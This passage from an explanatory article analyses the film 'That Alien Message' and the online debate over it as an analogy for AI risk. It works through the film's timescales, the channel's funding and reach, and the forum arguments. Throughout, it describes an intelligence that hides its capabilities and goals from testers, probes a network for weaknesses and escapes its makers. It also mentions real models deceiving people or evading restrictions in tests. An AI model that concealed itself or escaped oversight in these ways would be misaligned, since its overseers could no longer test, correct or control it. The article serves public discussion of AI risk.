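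In the story, the humans hide their intelligence. Their motive in the film means they must also hide how much they care about keeping the simulation running. If an AI hid both, its makers would learn little by testing what it could do or by asking what it wanted.

### The film's clock

The escape is shorter and simpler in the film. A "skeleton crew" of the best and brightest replaces the nine cloned supergeniuses. The story's crew pays an alien with stolen money to mix vials that arrive in the post, while the film's crew needs only a few forged emails between aliens. Frost also cut Yudkowsky's closing joke, along with the essay it answers. In the joke, the aliens' own rationalists go around saying that there is a limit to how much anyone can extract from sensory data.

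Frost was more careful about time than one might expect from so light a script. By the narrator's account, the humans work for a million years before they can act in the outer world, receiving the equivalent of 167 minutes of video. At one frame every ten years, this gives the film's frame rate:

1,000,000 years ÷ 10 years per frame = 100,000 frames

100,000 frames ÷ (167 × 60 seconds) ≈ 10 frames per second

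One second for the aliens is therefore a hundred years for the humans, who live roughly three billion times as fast. The italic figures in the table follow from the narrator's numbers.

| Stage | Time for the humans | Time for the aliens |
|---|---|---|
| From the first Grid to the fifth | 40 years | *0.4 seconds* |
| Until people understand the lesson about rocks | about 1,000 years | *10 seconds* |
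| Until people first reply "rock" | *about 3,000 years* | *30 seconds* |
| Learning to talk and gaining access to the network | *180,000 years* | 30 minutes |
| Searching the network for weaknesses | *30,000 years* | 5 minutes |
| All the work before the final wait | 1 million years | *167 minutes* |
| Waiting for the proteins | *26 million years* | 3 days |

The table shows the aliens' side of events, which the story describes less clearly. They start a program, show it a rock, and get an answer half a minute later. Nothing about that would alarm anyone, but within three hours the program has broken into their network and written the instructions for the machines that will free it.

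The humans' speed advantage over the aliens is about nineteen times as large in the story as in the film. Yudkowsky's numbers are consistent with each other, since a hundred million people passing through a crew of nine would fill half a billion years if each served for 45 years. The argument works with either ratio, because even in the film an alien's one-minute pause would give the humans six thousand years.

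The clock also helps separate the film's two main claims, about learning from little data and about escaping. People work out most of the aliens' physics from four frames, but their escape draws on far more data. By the end of the million years they have received the equivalent of 100,000 frames, or about 52 gigabytes, which is 25,000 times as much. Someone who thinks it's absurd to learn that much physics from four frames could still believe in the escape.

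The narrator's arithmetic is wrong only once, for the three-day wait for the proteins at the end. He says the wait lasts "lifetimes", which is true but far too small. At the film's own rate, it lasts about 325,000 lifetimes of eighty years each, 26 times as long as everything the humans have done until then. The "million-year conspiracy" therefore takes 27 million years.

Those three days also make up 96% of the time the escape takes in the aliens' world. The humans can think for a century in each alien second, but they can't speed up an alien laboratory. Until the proteins are ready, the plan would fail if an alien asked a colleague about an email the colleague never sent.

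## Who watched the film and what they said

The film leaves viewers to notice that it might be about AI. Some commenters on two forums where the channel announced it did notice, and they disagreed about how good the comparison was. The size of the wider audience is harder to determine because the sites that track YouTube give dated totals for the whole channel but no count for this film.

### The channel's audience

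vidIQ's *Rational Animations YouTube Channel Stats* (2025) puts the channel at 351,000 subscribers and 22,944,470 views on 21 April 2025, seven months after the film came out. By 17 August 2026, according to OutlierKit's *Rational Animations YouTube channel analysis*, it had about 470,000 subscribers and 34.2 million views. The channel was gaining just under 10,000 views a day in the month before the first count and averaged about 23,000 a day between the two, although the sites may not count in quite the same way.

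These totals are a poor guide to any one video, because a video about Conway's Game of Life, a cellular automaton, accounts for 5.5 million views, about a sixth of the total. OutlierKit's commentary lists *That Alien Message* among the parables behind the channel's biggest successes, but an AI wrote the commentary and it gives no figure for the film.

OutlierKit also estimates that 85% of the channel's viewers are men, three quarters are under 35 and most live in the United States. It infers this from titles, descriptions and other channels the same people watch, without access to YouTube's own data. Such estimates can be very rough. vidIQ estimated that the channel earned $454 to $1,400 a month in 2025, while OutlierKit's estimate for 2026 was $70 to $228, although the channel's views had risen by half.

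On either estimate, advertising pays for very little of the animation. Most of the money comes from grants. Good Ventures' *Rational Animations* (2024) records a grant of $1,495,355 over two years, from February 2024, for animating videos about AI risk, rationality and related subjects. The film came out seven months into that period, so the grant probably helped pay for it.

### What a dollar buys

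In September 2025, Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen (2025), in *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, tried to compare what different channels achieve with their money. Chen works at Manifund, a platform that had funded several AI safety videos, and Abramovitch helps it choose projects. Their basic unit is the viewer-minute, one minute of video watched by one person, which they adjust for quality:

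quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × length × share watched × *Q*a × *Q*f × *Q*m

They divide the total by what the channel cost, counting the value of unpaid work and subtracting any revenue.

For channels that sent no data, Abramovitch and Chen assumed that people watch a third of each video. One view of the twelve-minute film would then count as four viewer-minutes. Michaël Trazzi, who makes AI safety videos and thought the study had underrated them, replied that people watched about 40% of a good twelve-minute video of his, but only 12% of his most popular podcasts. If his figures are typical, the assumption slightly underestimates how much people watch of films this length and greatly overestimates how much they watch of podcasts.

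The three *Q* factors are matters of judgement. *Q*a measures how much influence the audience has, where a random person from the whole world scores 1. Rational Animations received a 4, and Rob Miles's channel received a 12. *Q*f measures how well a minute of video conveys an important message, relative to an average minute from Miles. *Q*m runs from −1 to 1 and depends on how far the rater agrees with the message. The authors invited readers to copy the spreadsheet and enter their own values.

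Rational Animations came eighth, mainly because of its budget, which Abramovitch said was larger than all the other channels' budgets combined. He had first estimated its funding at roughly $3.5 million, mostly from published grants, but the channel told him it was $4,395,132.

Trazzi was surprised to see such a polished channel so low, and thought the threefold gap between its audience and Miles's was too wide. He argued that people think of Miles first because Miles was the earliest AI safety YouTuber and one of the few who appear on camera. Abramovitch answered that all of the roughly fifty people he had asked named Miles first, and that three said they worked in AI safety because of Miles's videos. The gap is especially odd for *That Alien Message*, which Miles narrates. But the channel was also eighth without the weights, so they do not explain its low position.

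Michael Dickens, another commenter, ranked the channels by views per dollar instead. Rational Animations came ninth out of ten, with about five. At that rate, a video as long as the film would get about 20 viewer-minutes per dollar. By the study's own estimates, a dollar buys about 8 viewer-minutes through YouTube advertising, or 10 if it is spent paying people the average world wage to watch. The channel therefore still seems to be a cheaper way to get people's attention than buying it directly.

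Fiction can cost much less. William Kiely pointed to *Writing Doom*, Suzy Shepherd's 27-minute film about superintelligence, which had 507,000 views. If the $20,000 prize it won covered all its costs, including her time, the film got about 228 viewer-minutes per dollar. Kiely also suspected that short films like hers change more minds per minute than ordinary videos about AI safety, though he offered this only as an intuition. If he is right, that would count in favour of *That Alien Message* too.

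Several commenters objected to using viewer-minutes as the measure. Jeff Kaufman said he would rather have 100 million people watch a two-minute introduction than 4 million watch for an hour. The second option scores higher under the study's method, with 240 million viewer-minutes against 200 million. A commenter called lilly compared counting viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases they prevent. Abramovitch accepted that watch time is an imperfect proxy, but thought people very rarely act on something they have watched for less than a minute.

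A few days later, Trazzi's *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025) proposed counting what viewers do. Siliconversations, a small channel, had urged people to email their political representatives about AI, using a tool made by the campaign group ControlAI. At least 2,000 emails followed from no more than 80,000 views, or one for every 40 views. Rational Animations' video with ControlAI had 1.4 million views, but Trazzi had heard from both organisations that it led to many fewer emails. Even 2,000 emails would have been only one for every 700 views.

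*That Alien Message* would score nothing on this test, because it doesn't ask viewers to do anything and never mentions AI. That seems too harsh, and Trazzi noted that a video may be the first step in a career change that takes years. Counting minutes is too generous, because it gives the film full credit for viewers who saw only a story about aliens. A survey would come closer to measuring what viewers learned. The founder of the Existential Risk Observatory, who posts as Otto, said his group asks people whether AI threatens human existence before and after they see an article or video. On average, 22% changed their minds and kept their new view. Asking the same questions of people who had just watched *That Alien Message* would show whether they understood its parallel with AI.

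### Reactions on LessWrong

For now, the best evidence on that point comes from comments. The announcement on LessWrong received ten comments and 144 points, the site's measure of readers' votes. That was the highest score of any post on Writer's list from September 2023 to July 2025, ahead of the ControlAI video's 100. But many of the voters already knew Yudkowsky's work, and the post included the whole script, so the score partly reflects affection for a familiar story.

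One commenter assumed that the film was about the risks of AI and added, "If so, yes, I'm terrified." Another took the machine's side and said that, as a superintelligence, they would want to scan and emulate every human brain to learn about their own origins, and would study the outer universe deeply before rebuilding it.

A third commenter joked about wanting more decimal places for the 1.005 seconds between flickers, to work out how many fingers the aliens have. This presumably assumes that the interval is a round number in the aliens' own units, and that they count in a base that matches their hands, as we do. The story is about this kind of inference.

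Someone else asked what the metaphor gains from having most of humanity wait out the conspiracy in cryonic suspension. One answer was that it gains nothing. Yudkowsky needed a society that could stay much the same for a very long time, and he had said in the original that some details were there only to make the world coherent. Another answer was that the humans in the story want everyone to live to see the escape. The first answer is more useful to someone reading the film as a parable, because a computer program doesn't age and wouldn't need suspension.

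A commenter in the thread also linked to "Starwink", a retelling of the story in fewer than 10,000 words, and offered it as an alternative point of view. Alicorn, a fiction writer well known on LessWrong, had written it on commission.

### Is it a good analogy for AI?

The announcement received 43 points on the Effective Altruism Forum and drew a sharper argument there. The forum's automatic summary, an accidental test of the script, covers the code, the simulation and the escape in six numbered points, none of which mentions AI.

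titotal, the physicist who had criticised the falling-apple passage the year before, replied the day after the film came out. In the discussion of *That Alien Message*, titotal called it "a really fun short story, and a really bad analogy for AI risk". The comment received 20 points, more than any of the replies.

titotal's first objection concerned computing power. The humans in the film have a whole universe in which to think, build computers and run physical experiments. An AI has only the computers people give it. Until it has taken over part of the world, humanity as a whole will usually have more computing power than it does, and taking over that part is much of the difficulty. titotal therefore thought it misleading to suggest that an AI would have thousands of years for its experiments.

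This objection is weaker than it was in 2024. By late 2026 the leading AI companies used large teams of AI agents to write their code and help with their research, so an AI could have a great deal of computing power without seizing any. But titotal is still right about the scale. An agent that did eight hours of programming in one minute would work 480 times as fast as a person, compared with three billion times in the film. The makers of a real AI also control the computers it runs on and would have much longer to notice a problem.

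titotal's second objection was to a scene set after a thousand years and about a hundred frames, when the humans' leading theory is that the aliens evolved asexually, with occasional exchanges of genetic material and brain content. titotal found this ridiculous, because too many kinds of creature could touch a rock in the same way for a video to show which kind it is. titotal also argued that the humans couldn't work out what the aliens breathe, because the aliens' chemistry would have its own five-dimensional periodic table, about which the humans know nothing.

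titotal has the better of this one. A tentacle on a rock probably correlates very weakly with how its owner reproduces, so by Yudkowsky's own reasoning the frames would reveal little about it. The narrator does call the theory only the most likely one, but a hundred frames seem too few even for that. The mistake does less damage to the comparison with AI. Companies train their models on vast amounts of human writing, including biology textbooks, so a real AI can learn about its makers by reading what they have written about themselves. The film's humans get that chance only when they reach the aliens' network.

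titotal's last objection was that the aliens have apparently never done this before. A real AI would come after many weaker ones and would exist alongside many others, so people would be more likely to get a "warning shot", a failure serious enough to alarm them but not to destroy them. In titotal's version of the film, the aliens' first message isn't "rock". They announce that the last people they contacted broke into their internet and got others killed, that they are watching everything, and that they will delete the universe at the first sign of trouble.

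The world of late 2026 looks more like titotal's version than the film's. Several companies have released long series of models, and researchers have caught some of them deceiving people or trying to get around restrictions in tests. Aliens with that experience would hardly have connected their prisoners to the network after half an hour. But companies have kept building more capable systems while their monitoring methods remain imperfect, so a warning does not guarantee that anyone will stop. A warning can also help the wrong side, since titotal's message tells the humans what gave their predecessors away, which would be very useful to people already determined to hide how clever they are.

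mako yass, another forum member, agreed that it was worth discussing where the film and reality differ, but did not think the differences made it a bad analogy. No analogy, in this view, is strong enough to reason from. Someone who reasons by analogy carries a "little bag of stories", pulls out the one that most resembles the present, and acts as if it were happening again. Someone who reasons well uses stories to improve a general model of the world, which should still work in situations unlike any of them. mako yass thought Yudkowsky might have written partly for the first kind of person, but would not have wanted readers of LessWrong to use the story in that way.

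This is a fair defence of telling the story, but it doesn't settle which lessons belong in the model. The story's warning against judging a mind by what its makers have taught it still holds despite titotal's objections, but the film's timetable doesn't, because it depends on the enormous difference in speed.

Another reader did not object to a fanciful story about one way things might go. This person worried that Yudkowsky seemed to expect something very like it, with no warning shots, extremely rapid progress, and an AI that was almost all-powerful and automatically malevolent. The film fits this description except for the automatic malevolence, since its humans escape to protect themselves.

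The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt took a position between titotal's and mako yass's. He agreed that the film was a poor analogy for AI risk, but called it a "semi-reasonable intuition pump", a thought experiment that makes a conclusion easier to grasp. His conclusion was that AIs far more capable than people would threaten humanity's existence if their goals conflicted with what people wanted and nobody had taken other serious precautions.

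Most of titotal's criticism doesn't apply to Greenblatt's narrower claim, because Greenblatt assumes what titotal disputes. Limited computing power and warnings from earlier systems are reasons to doubt that people would ever face such an AI unprepared. The film doesn't address these reasons, since its aliens are outmatched before they send the first frame.
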